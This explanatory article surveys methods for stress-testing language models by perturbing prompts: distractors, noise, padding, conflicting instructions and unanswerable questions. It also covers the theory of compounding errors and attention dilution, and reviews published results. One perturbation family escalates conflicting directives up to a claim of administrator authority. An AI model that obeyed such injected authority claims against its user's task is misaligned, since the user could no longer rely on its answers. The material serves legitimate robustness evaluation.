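# Stress-testing language models by making prompts more complex: what it finds, and what it misses in short prompts

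## What it means to stress-test a language model through its prompt

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. The prompt includes what a person types and any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt). Stress-testing a model through its prompt means taking a prompt the model handles well, making it harder in controlled steps, and recording where the answers start to go wrong. Anyone who can send the model questions can use this method, because it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

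Software splits a prompt into chunks called tokens before the model processes it. Anthropic's *tokens and embeddings* explains that the model receives a list of numbers, one for each token, from a vocabulary it learned, rather than letters or words. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens is about 75 words of ordinary English. Spelling, spacing and capital letters all affect how the text is split, so a typo that a human reader skips over can change what the model receives.

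### Why one accuracy score says little

Evaluators usually grade a model by running it through a fixed set of questions and reporting the share it gets right. Suppose two models each get 90 out of 100, but one misses the same ten questions every time, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of missing any question each time it is asked. A user can learn to work around the first model's errors but can do very little about the second's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference in consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. The first model gets a consistency of 1, and the second gets (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

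An accuracy score also depends on how each question is worded. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited well-known benchmarks in ways that should not matter: typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and paraphrases. Average performance fell by up to about 21 percent, and a single type of edit changed the ranking of six freely downloadable models in 63 percent of cases. The second figure sounds a little worse than it is, because it counts cases where only two closely matched models swapped places, but leaderboards exist to separate such models. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes of wording lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, by 7 percent of the baseline for GPT-5-nano and 36 percent for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, though the drop was not statistically significant for one of the seven.

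Testers apparently can't infer this sort of fragility from how hard the questions are. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found no systematic link between a task's difficulty and how well performance on it held up under perturbation. Most of the models coped well when a software tool timed out or returned an error, but many had more trouble with rephrased instructions, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect.

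### The test loop

A stress test starts from a seed prompt, the original and unmodified prompt, for which the tester already knows the correct answer. Grade-school word problems are popular seeds because the answer is a single number that a script can check. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, starts from a hundred of them. Here is an invented one:

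> Lena buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. Lena gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does Lena have left?

Four times 12 is 48, and subtracting 9 leaves 39. The seed prompt has severity level 0. A model's baseline accuracy is the share of seed prompts it answers correctly.

Next the tester applies a perturbation, a deliberate change made to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Here the perturbations are distractors, added material that looks relevant but doesn't change the correct answer. Each level keeps the sentences from the level below and adds one more before the question.

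| Severity level | Sentence added | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her brother is 7 years old. | 39 |
| 2 | The shop also sells erasers in packs of 6, and Lena looks at 3 packs but buys none. | 39 |
| 3 | Lena's friend Omar bought 5 boxes of the same pencils last week and kept them all. | 39 |

Before sending anything to the model, the tester has to check that 39 is still the right answer, which is easy to get wrong. Had the first added sentence been "Lena already has 5 pencils at home," the best answer would arguably be 44, and the script would penalise models for reading carefully. A new answer counts as a failure only if the change is an answer-preserving perturbation, one that leaves the correct answer the same. Golsefid automates the check. A script confirms that the original numbers survive, and language models judge whether the meaning is unchanged and the added text is irrelevant.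 Of 5,673 candidate prompts, 4,473 passed, so about one in five was unusable. Using language models to vet tests of language models is a bit uncomfortable, and Golsefid concedes that the judges may introduce their own biases. Romanou and colleagues also used a model as judge, but had three human experts label samples of the riskiest edits; 99.8 percent of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

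The tester then queries the model, preferably more than once, because replies are partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random they are, but Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. A single wrong answer at level 2 might therefore be due to chance. Rabanser and colleagues run every task five times. Golsefid queries each seed three times but each perturbed prompt only once. Romanou and colleagues also rely on single runs, so they treat their estimate of how much variation comes from the prompt as an upper bound.

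The tester scores the replies, raises the severity and repeats the process until the model reaches its breaking point, the lowest severity level at which performance falls below a threshold fixed in advance. Golsefid sets the threshold at 80 percent of baseline accuracy. Suppose that across a hundred seeds like Lena's, a model gets 95 right at level 0, then 93, 88 and 71 at the next three levels. Its threshold is 76, so it breaks at level 3. In Golsefid's results, Google's gemini-2.5-flash answered 94 percent of the seeds correctly and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini 89 percent. Despite this small gap, gpt-4o-mini broke at level 1 when irrelevant sentences were added, while gemini-2.5-flash did not break at any of the five levels.

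For most types of perturbation, Golsefid assigns levels by the fraction of the character sequence that changed, with separate cut-offs for each type. Anyone can reproduce these levels, but they measure how much of the text changed and only loosely reflect how much harder the problem became. Level 3 for typos is therefore hardly comparable to level 3 for distractors.

### Four ways to grow, three ways to be short

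Distractors made Lena's problem more complex, but testers can also complicate a prompt in other ways. A result means little unless the reader knows which way the tester chose.

The simplest way to make a prompt more complex is to add text. If a tester puts three paragraphs about the pencil shop's opening hours and window display before the problem, the model has to find the same three useful sentences in a longer prompt. Distractors also add text, but they contain details that look relevant. Omar's 5 boxes, for example, look like something to multiply by 12. To tell whether a model is struggling with the misleading details or only with the added length, a tester needs a comparison prompt padded with the same amount of plainly irrelevant text.

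Adding instructions works differently. If the prompt also requires the answer to be in French, in one sentence, with the number spelled out, the answer is still 39, but the reply can now be wrong in several more ways. Instructions can also contradict one another, which Golsefid tests as a separate type.

Finally, a tester can add dependent steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Suppose Lena divides her remaining pencils equally among 3 friends, each friend then buys 2 more, and the question becomes how many each friend has. The answer is now 15, and a mistake in the first subtraction makes every later result wrong. Because the added steps change the correct answer, the tester must work out a new one at every level. Lower accuracy is also weaker evidence of a flaw in the model here than it is with distractors, because the problem itself is harder and people would make more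 mistakes on it too.

All of these make the prompt longer. An additive test is a stress test whose perturbations only add to the seed prompt, so it cannot produce a prompt shorter than the seed. How much that matters depends on what "short" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

A short prompt can leave nothing out and still take a lot of work to answer. For example, "How many prime numbers are there below 1,000?" is only eight words long, but answering it from scratch can use a great many reasoning tokens, which some models generate internally before they show an answer. OpenAI counts these separately from the tokens in the prompt, so its counts can show when a short prompt takes a lot of work.

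A prompt can also be short on information. If Lena's problem left out "Each box holds 12 pencils", no number would be correct, and the right reply would be to point out the gap or ask about it. The prompt would be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to settle what is being asked or what a good answer is. Even a very long prompt can be short in this sense, because unrelated text doesn't supply the missing information.

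A prompt can also be short in the sense that it requires little reasoning. Finding the date at the top of a forty-page contract takes a single step. Some prompts are short in both senses. Asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road takes few words and hardly any reasoning, but the answer depends on the unstated fact that the car has to be there.

### Where the practice comes from

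Programmers were breaking software with oversized input long before language models existed. In a mailing-list message that McVoy (2022) quotes, the Unix veteran Douglas McIlroy recalls that "Dennis" (presumably Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix) once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's main directory. Many of the programs crashed, and McIlroy adds that this surprised nobody and that nobody rushed to fix them.

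Systematic stress-testing of software with random input dates from 1988. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin, Barton Miller was working from home over a phone line during a thunderstorm when noise on the line put garbage characters into his commands, and ordinary programs kept crashing. He turned the problem into a class project. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports that random characters crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of the utility programs on each version of Unix the team tested fully. The team varied the input length from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000 bytes, a crude severity scale. Later "fuzzers" start with a set of existing inputs, called seeds. They pick one, alter it, run the program on it, and keep the altered input if it exercised new code.

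Fuzzing's method of detecting failures did not carry over to language models. In fuzzing, a program passes unless it crashes or hangs. In the Wisconsin chapter's example, a compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass. A language model will usually produce a fluent reply whether or not it is right, so a test that looked only for crashes would find almost nothing. This is why the seeds must have known answers.

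Aviation contributed the idea of searching for failures and asking how likely they are. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their program adjusted the pilots' manoeuvres in a simulator to search for the most probable route to a near mid-air collision. It found such a route in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 among three. The encounters started from positions likely to end badly, and many of the failures needed very unusual flying, so these figures are not collision rates. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, there may have been no collision to find, or the search may have missed it. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*,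 have since applied the method to language models that make driving decisions.

The most direct precursor is CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues based on ideas from software engineering (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020). Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the output and count how often the output changes. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not alter whether software classes the tweet as positive or negative, but with Google's commercial service of the time it did in 20.8 percent of cases. Answer-preserving perturbations apply the same idea to prompts.

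CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which perturb nothing. They are collections of simple examples, each aimed at one basic ability. For instance, "This aircraft is not private" should be classified as neutral. The five systems tested failed on between 39.6 and 98.4 percent of such sentences. These were classifiers from 2019 and 2020, far weaker than a current language model, so the failure rates are only of historical interest. But the classifiers failed on sentences to which nothing had been added. A tester who kept only the sentences they got right, then added typos and web links, could have learned plenty about the effects of those additions without discovering the trouble with "not." The same worry applies to language models and their prompts. What does a test that only adds complexity reveal, and what does it miss?

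## Theory: how added complexity magnifies small error rates, and what adding cannot reach

A model that gets a single step of arithmetic right 99 percent of the time will nearly always look fine on one-step questions. Suppose a task needs n such steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The model fails half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999.

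| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 20 steps | 70 steps | 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 93% | 50% |

If a model makes errors on 1 percent of steps, twenty one-step trials have a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, of producing at least one failure. About half of 70-step trials fail, so twenty of them should produce about ten failures. Longer tasks also separate models that look alike on short ones. The two models in the table differ by less than one percentage point at one step and by 44 points at 70 steps.

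Twenty 70-step trials contain 1,400 steps, and 1,400 one-step trials would be just as likely to reveal a 1 percent error rate. The longer trials only save the tester from writing more prompts and checking more answers, but a wrong final answer doesn't show which of the 70 steps failed.

### Where the formula breaks down

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula extends to any success rate s, with a model managing about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate drops below s. They assume that accuracy stays constant from step to step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. They then test how well this describes real models.

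The models' task was to keep a running total. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total, so it needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have got at most about 95.5 percent of turns right. Its first-turn accuracy was well above that, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on.

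To test whether the growing length of the conversation explains this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers. When the history contained only correct totals, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Planting wrong totals lowered accuracy at turn 100, and planting more of them lowered it further. The models apparently continued the pattern of an error-prone transcript. For such models, pⁿ overestimates success on long tasks, at least if the tester measures p on the first step. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since leading models now usually reason first, this effect may matter less than it did in 2025.

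The formula pⁿ underestimates the success rate of a model that corrects some of its own errors. If the model repairs a fraction r of them, its effective error rate per step is (1 − r)(1 − p). With p = 0.99 and half of all errors repaired, the chance of success falls to 50 percent after 138 steps instead of 69.

How often models do this depends a lot on where the error came from. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases, although their written reasoning ended in the wrong one. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error within its reasoning, in 42.7 percent of the grade-school problems and 81.9 percent of a harder set.

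On unaltered problems, where any errors were the models' own, the models reached a right answer from wrong reasoning at most 1.9 percent of the time. That figure somewhat understates how often they recovered, because it counts all problems, including the great majority where the reasoning never went wrong. Among problems where the reasoning ended up wrong, the best recovery rate was about 11 percent, which would move the 50 percent point from 69 steps to just under 80. Neither figure includes errors that a model made and fixed before its reasoning ended.

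Other results suggest that no single value of r fits all models and tasks. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four small open models solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even after learning where their error was. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern-matching.

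There is also the question of what counts as a step. A popular version of the argument applies the formula to every token the model writes. At a 1 percent error rate per token, only 37 percent of 100-token answers would be correct, and long answers would be hopeless. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and propose two error rates, one for k "key" tokens and a far lower one for the other n − k:

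P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If k grows slowly, so does the risk. Arbuzov and colleagues based this on other people's results and did not fit it to data, so it is more a proposal than a finding. But it explains why the type of added complexity matters. Seventy more dependent subtractions add seventy decisions, while seventy more sentences about the pencil shop's window display add many tokens but hardly any decisions.

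### What long tasks imply about short ones

Real work doesn't come divided into equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an AI agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a person would need, which gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. He used data from METR, an organisation that gives the same tasks to people and AI agents.

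Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. If a task's length is a fraction f of the half-life, a constant risk gives a success rate of 0.5 to the power f. Hamilton's curve replaces f with fᵏ, where k is about 0.6 for most agents. For a task one hundredth as long as the half-life, the constant-risk formula predicts a failure rate of 0.7 percent, and Hamilton's predicts 4.3 percent. Anyone who uses the constant-risk formula to work backwards from long tasks will therefore underestimate the failure rate on tasks this short by a factor of about six.

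However, the title of Ord's post probably claims too much. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve drawn across many tasks cannot show whether risk falls within any of them. If half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, each with its own constant risk of failure per minute, the success rate drops quickly at first as tasks get longer, because the hard ones fail quickly. Once tasks are long enough that the agent nearly always fails the hard ones, the success rate declines more slowly. The average risk per minute therefore seems to fall, even though it stays constant within each task.

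Repeated runs of the same task can tell these cases apart. If the risk within each task is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the success rate of a single run on tasks twice as long. Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model, and found evidence of rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data release. The finding of rising risk depends on several assumptions the data can't confirm, and in the newer release it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

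The mixture of easy and hard tasks matters more here than the direction of the risk. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, a model can repeatedly fail some short ones even when its average on short tasks is excellent. "Short" means quick for a person, and a quick task can have a long prompt.

### Diluted attention

Extra text can cause errors even when it adds no steps. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which decide what to write next by giving every earlier token a relevance score and converting the scores into weights that sum to 1. The conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If one relevant token leads each of the n − 1 others by a gap of D, its weight is

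eᴰ / (eᴰ + n − 1)

With D = 5, eᴰ is about 148, so the relevant token gets 0.60 of the weight in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.015 in a prompt of 10,000. The token is the same in both prompts, but in the longer one it shares the weight with 9,900 more tokens.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows. The paper also tests a tiny model trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The model was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items and 12.4 percent of the time with 16,384.

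The relevant token may not lose much weight until the prompt is very long. Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest score in each attention head (a unit that computes its own set of weights) in two of Google's Gemma models. The difference averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, so D = 5 is realistic for a typical head, though slightly low. But the largest difference in the smaller model was 14.8. If the relevant token led by that much, it would still get more than 99 percent of the head's weight at 10,000 tokens.

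The formula also shows why distractors do more damage than padding. A distractor token that scores as high as the relevant one takes as much weight as 148 plainly irrelevant tokens, so one well-chosen sentence about Omar's boxes could do more damage than a page about opening hours.

For the relevant token to keep half the weight, D must equal ln(n − 1), so it has to grow by about 2.3 each time the prompt becomes ten times longer. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement. Developers' standard countermeasure is to multiply all scores by the logarithm of n, which meets this requirement. The table applies this scaling, with D still set to 5 at 100 tokens.

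| Tokens in the prompt | Weight with D fixed at 5 | Weight with logarithmic scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.69 |

*Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) reports that Llama 4 and Qwen use this trick. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a simplified model, that log n is the right order of magnitude for this scaling. With too little scaling, the attention weights even out, and with too much, each token attends only to itself. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that a model called HypeNet performed poorly on longer texts without the scaling.

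Scaling attention scores only partly solves the problem. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one scaling factor cannot suit every head. Models also direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens, whatever they contain. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model with standard fine-tuning gave 13.5 percent of its attention to the content of a 4,096-token sample, and a modified training method raised this to 41.4 percent. Scaling also doesn't help when a distractor scores as high as the relevant token, because it multiplies both scores equally.

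### Why a short prompt can be the hard one

Compounding and dilution both imply that shorter prompts are easier, because they have fewer steps to get wrong and less text to divide the model's attention. So if a model fails on a very short prompt, something else must be the cause. For example, the prompt may contain too few clues to override the model's habitual answer.

Suppose a model is asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road, and that for short trips in general it favours "walk" over "drive" by odds of 20 to 1. If the words "car wash" shift the odds towards driving by a factor of 4, they are still 5 to 1 for walking, so the model is wrong 83 percent of the time. If the prompt also says "My car is filthy and I want to get it cleaned", and this shifts the odds by a further factor of 10, they become 2 to 1 for driving, and the model is wrong 33 percent of the time. Another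 clue as strong as that sentence would reduce errors to about 5 percent.

These numbers are invented, although researchers have measured real odds for this question. Multiplying the factors assumes that each clue has the same effect whatever else the prompt contains. That can't be exactly right, since two sentences about dirt give much the same clue. A bigger problem is that no single edit can test the account, because the factor is defined as the new odds divided by the old ones. The account makes a prediction only if the same clue has a similar effect in many prompts.

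If this is even roughly right, the seed is the hardest prompt in some stress tests. Each relevant sentence added to it makes the question easier, so accuracy would rise with the severity level, the opposite of what a tester would expect. Irrelevant sentences would have little effect, and the model would be about as wrong at level 5 as at level 0.

### What the hard-prompt theorems prove

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove theorems about prompts that are too short and prompts that are too long. They use "short" and "long" in an unusual sense, relative to the length of the desired answer. A hard prompt is ordinary text, as opposed to numbers that a training process tunes. Yu and colleagues put one fixed prompt in front of every query and leave the model's weights unchanged. If the answer has L tokens, the prompt may have up to c × Lᵈ tokens,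 where c is a constant. Prompts are short when d is below 1 and long when d is above 1.

For any given transformer, a short prompt makes almost no difference to the average loss per token, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, once the answer is long enough. This is dilution again, because the prompt's share of the text the model attends to shrinks as the answer grows. A short prompt may improve the start of a long proof but has little influence on the end.

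They also make a counting argument. With a toy vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 1,110 possible prompts of one to three tokens and ten billion possible answers of ten tokens. Each prompt can produce at most two answers at least half the time, so these short prompts can reliably produce at most 2,220 of the ten billion answers. Most of the rest are gibberish, and the theorem doesn't show that they include any answer a person would want.

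Long prompts have the opposite problem, because the query becomes too small a part of the text to matter. If a long enough prompt gets the model to produce an answer longer than the query, the model will produce that answer almost as readily for any other query with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length stays proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for particular transformers they construct.

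These results apply only to prompts that are long enough, and that length could be far beyond any real prompt. The transformer in the proofs also uses plain softmax attention, without the logarithmic scaling that some real models have.

Yu and colleagues add a small experiment with four models and 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Asking for "a strict proof step by step" did not change the number of problems any model solved, with either one attempt or ten. Identical counts are odd because the models' replies are partly random. A medium-length prompt raised the largest model's score from 59 to 84, and a long one raised it to 77. The medium prompt was a summary of the solution to the problem being asked, and the long prompt combined the summaries for all 90 problems. The experiment therefore shows that a relevant hint helps and that adding 89 irrelevant ones reduces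 the benefit, which is a narrower result than the theorems' conclusions.

Little of this applies to the car-wash question. Its correct answer can be a single word, so the question isn't short by this definition. The counting argument is the most useful part, because it puts a limit on how much a few tokens can specify. The model has to use its training to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open.

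### The prompts an additive test never reaches

Additive tests have trouble finding short-prompt failures, whatever the model or the cause, because every prompt in such a test contains the whole seed. Lena's pencil problem has four sentences, and leaving out one, two or three of them gives 14 shorter prompts. The test never produces any of these, however many levels it adds, so it cannot reveal whether a model makes up a box size when the prompt doesn't give one.

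A long chain of steps can catch such failures if the model still fails the same questions inside the longer task. In that case, a model that always fails the same 1 percent of short questions would fail about half of all tasks made of 70 randomly chosen ones, just as with random errors. But when a model fails a short question for lack of clues, the text around that question in a longer task may well supply them.

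Some testers make the problem worse by keeping only the seed prompts that the model answers correctly, as at least one study of automated search has done. This makes sense if the aim is to show that added text causes errors, since the answer must be correct before the text is added. But it also discards short-prompt failures before the first perturbation, so a tester who did this could have missed the CheckList classifiers' errors on "not".

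Keeping every seed doesn't fully solve this if the tester measures the breaking point against baseline accuracy, as Golsefid does. A model that gets half the seeds right has a threshold of 40 percent, so it could stay at 50 percent through every level and never break, while a model that drops from 95 percent to 75 does break. The report would have to include baseline accuracy, as Golsefid's does, and readers would have to check it.

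Selecting seeds after a single run creates a different error. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each seed right. The tester runs every seed once and keeps the ones the model got right, so measured accuracy at level 0 is 100 percent. On the next run, accuracy will be about 90 percent even if the added text has no effect. The tester may blame the distractors for this ten-point drop when the model was already unreliable on the original seeds. Rerunning the unmodified seeds alongside the perturbed ones would expose the mistake.

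Starting with a shorter seed lets additions reach more prompts, but the seed must have a correct answer that the additions preserve. The empty prompt, from which additions can reach any prompt, has no correct answer. Underspecified seeds have a similar problem. When the tester adds the missing box size to Lena's problem, the correct reply changes from a clarifying question to 39, so the perturbation is no longer answer-preserving.

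Some short seeds, such as the car-wash question, do have a fixed correct answer. But adding text to a seed produces only prompts that contain it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token prompts, none of which contains another. To find out which short prompts fail, a tester has to try many different ones, score them at level 0, and keep the failures. This is essentially CheckList's minimum functionality test, and it is well worth doing, but it doesn't require adding anything. To find out which missing detail makes a model fail, the tester has to remove sentences as well as add them.

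## Experiments that perturb the same problems at rising severity

Golsefid (August 2026) changed 100 grade-school maths problems in seven ways at five levels of severity, which produced 4,473 usable prompts, and tested four models on them. Most perturbation studies change a prompt in only one way and by one amount, then report how far accuracy fell. Golsefid reports a separate result for each model and each kind of change, so a reader can see which changes make a model fail and at what severity.

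### Seven kinds of change

| Family | What changes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording | 573 |
| Noise | Spelling, with some corrupted characters and words | 751 |
| Formatting | The layout, with every word kept | 818 |
| Distractors | Irrelevant but plausible sentences join the problem | 605 |
| Padding | Unneeded material on the same topic joins the problem | 737 |
| Conflicting instructions | Directives that contradict the task follow the problem | 600 |
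| Unanswerable questions | The problem no longer has an answer | 389 |

In the first six families the correct answer stays the same. In the seventh, the model should refuse or point out what is wrong with the question.

The validity checks differ by perturbation family. For paraphrase, noise, distractors and padding, a language model checks that the new text still implies the original problem, and a second check covers the meaning of the changes. Formatting changes leave all the words in place, so a script is enough to check them. For conflicting instructions, a language-model judge is the only check on meaning. For unanswerable questions, the judge has to confirm that the problem has no answer.

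A language model also writes the prompts, and a request for a heavy paraphrase can produce a light one. Golsefid therefore labels each prompt with its measured severity, whatever level the request specified. For five of the families, the measure is the share of the text that changed:

score = 1 − 2M/T

M is the number of characters that match between the two versions, and T is their combined length. Suppose a 200-character problem gains a 100-character distractor. All 200 original characters still match, and the two versions total 500 characters, so the score is 1 − 2M/T = 1 − 400/500 = 0.2. A 600-character distractor would give 0.6.

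This measure doesn't suit the other two families. Golsefid grades conflicting instructions by how forceful they are, from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a claim of administrator authority at level 5. For unanswerable questions, the five levels are different kinds of fault: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, a made-up entity and an impossible premise.

Golsefid summarises each model's results with three measures: accuracy, Stability and the Collapse Point. Stability, despite its name, doesn't measure whether a model's answers stay the same. It is accuracy with extra weight on the prompts that changed most:

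Stability = Σ(correct × score) / Σ(score)

Suppose a model answers four prompts, three with a score of 0.1 and one with a score of 0.6, and gets one wrong. Its accuracy is 75 percent whichever one it misses. Its Stability is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, if it misses a lightly changed prompt, but 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, if it misses the heavily changed one.

The Collapse Point is Golsefid's name for the breaking point. It uses ordinary accuracy, and L₀ stands for the unmodified problems:

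Collapse Point = the lowest level k at which accuracy(Lₖ) < 0.80 × accuracy(L₀)

### Which changes broke which models

The table gives Stability for each family, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there was one.

| | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
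| Noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (level 2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Distractors | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (level 1) | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (level 3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (level 5) | 0.740 (level 5) | 0.692 (level 2) | 0.561 (level 4) |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.695 (level 3) | 0.662 (level 3) | 0.709 (level 3) | 0.768 (level 5) |

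The two strongest models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash, withstood paraphrase, noise, formatting, distractors and padding at every level. Of the two weaker models, gpt-4o-mini coped with typos but not with extra material, while phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model that Golsefid ran locally, showed almost the opposite pattern. A single average would hide this difference, which matters to someone choosing a model to read badly typed messages.

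o4-mini is a reasoning model and showed no sign of trouble with noise, but reasoning doesn't always protect a model from such edits. Romanou and colleagues found that perturbations lower the quality of the written reasoning, and they suggest that reasoning helps mainly when it escapes the damage.

All four models failed when given conflicting instructions. Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct, but a different answer may not always be a mistake. If someone pastes in a problem and then tells the model to disregard part of it, they may want the model to follow the second instruction.

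How often the models flagged an unanswerable question depended heavily on what was wrong with it. They flagged 92 to 95 percent of problems with missing information and 78 to 90 percent of those with fabricated evidence. They did worse on questions about values nobody can know yet (36 to 74 percent) and made-up entities (33 to 67 percent). The three models that Golsefid reached through their developers' APIs flagged only 7 to 8 percent of problems with impossible premises. For the rest of those problems, they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

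This is worse than it first sounds, because the prompt told the models to look out for false premises and impossible scenarios and not to invent an answer. But some impossible problems have clear arithmetic. If Lena bought her 4 boxes of pencils on the surface of the Sun, many people would still say she had 39 left.

Oddly, phi4-mini flagged 47 percent of impossible premises, far more than the other models. This may not mean that it is better at spotting them. Golsefid used the special prompt only for unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Using the same prompt on some ordinary problems would have shown how often each model refuses when it shouldn't. Also, gpt-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, scored these replies.

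### The cliff at level 5

When Golsefid pools all seven families, accuracy holds up fairly well until level 4 and then drops sharply. At level 5 it is 0.65 for o4-mini, 0.46 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.41 for the other two models. On a graph, this looks like the point at which the perturbations become too severe for every model.

Golsefid attributes the sharp drop to the impossible premises, which are all at level 5 only because they come fifth in Golsefid's list of faults. A question with an impossible premise is a different kind of question from one with missing information, and it isn't five times as severe in any sense. If Golsefid had listed impossible premises first, much of the drop would have appeared at level 1.

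But the published figures suggest that impossible premises aren't the whole explanation. o4-mini scored 65 percent on level 5 overall and 7 or 8 percent on impossible premises, so these can make up at most about 38 percent of the level-5 prompts, even if it got everything else right. Every model received the same prompts, so gemini-2.5-flash can't have scored more than about 70 percent on the rest of level 5, well below its baseline of 94 percent. Conflicting instructions presumably account for much of this drop, since they are the only answer-preserving family on which it did badly. phi4-mini's fall must have other causes entirely, because it did better on impossible premises (47 percent) than on level 5 as a whole (41 percent).

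Pooled curves have this problem whenever the mix of prompts changes between levels. Curves for single families are much easier to interpret.

### What a relative threshold does to weak models

Golsefid sets the threshold relative to each model's own baseline so that strong and weak models can be compared. But this can make a weak model look better than it is, because a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 doesn't count as a collapse, while a fall from 0.98 to 0.77 does.

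The rule is stricter on weak models when the drop is measured in percentage points. A model with a baseline of 0.60 can lose 12 points before it counts as collapsed, while one with a baseline of 0.98 can lose 19.6. Readers could mistake "no collapse" for "reliable". In Golsefid's results, phi4-mini never collapsed under paraphrase, but it got more than a quarter of the unmodified problems wrong.

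Chance can also produce a Collapse Point. The 605 distractor prompts average about 120 per level, so an accuracy near 0.75 has a standard error of about 4 points. A model close to its threshold could easily dip below it at one level and recover at the next, and the Collapse Point would reflect only the dip. Chance probably doesn't explain gpt-4o-mini's trouble with distractors, because its Stability across all levels, 0.683, is also below its threshold of 0.714.

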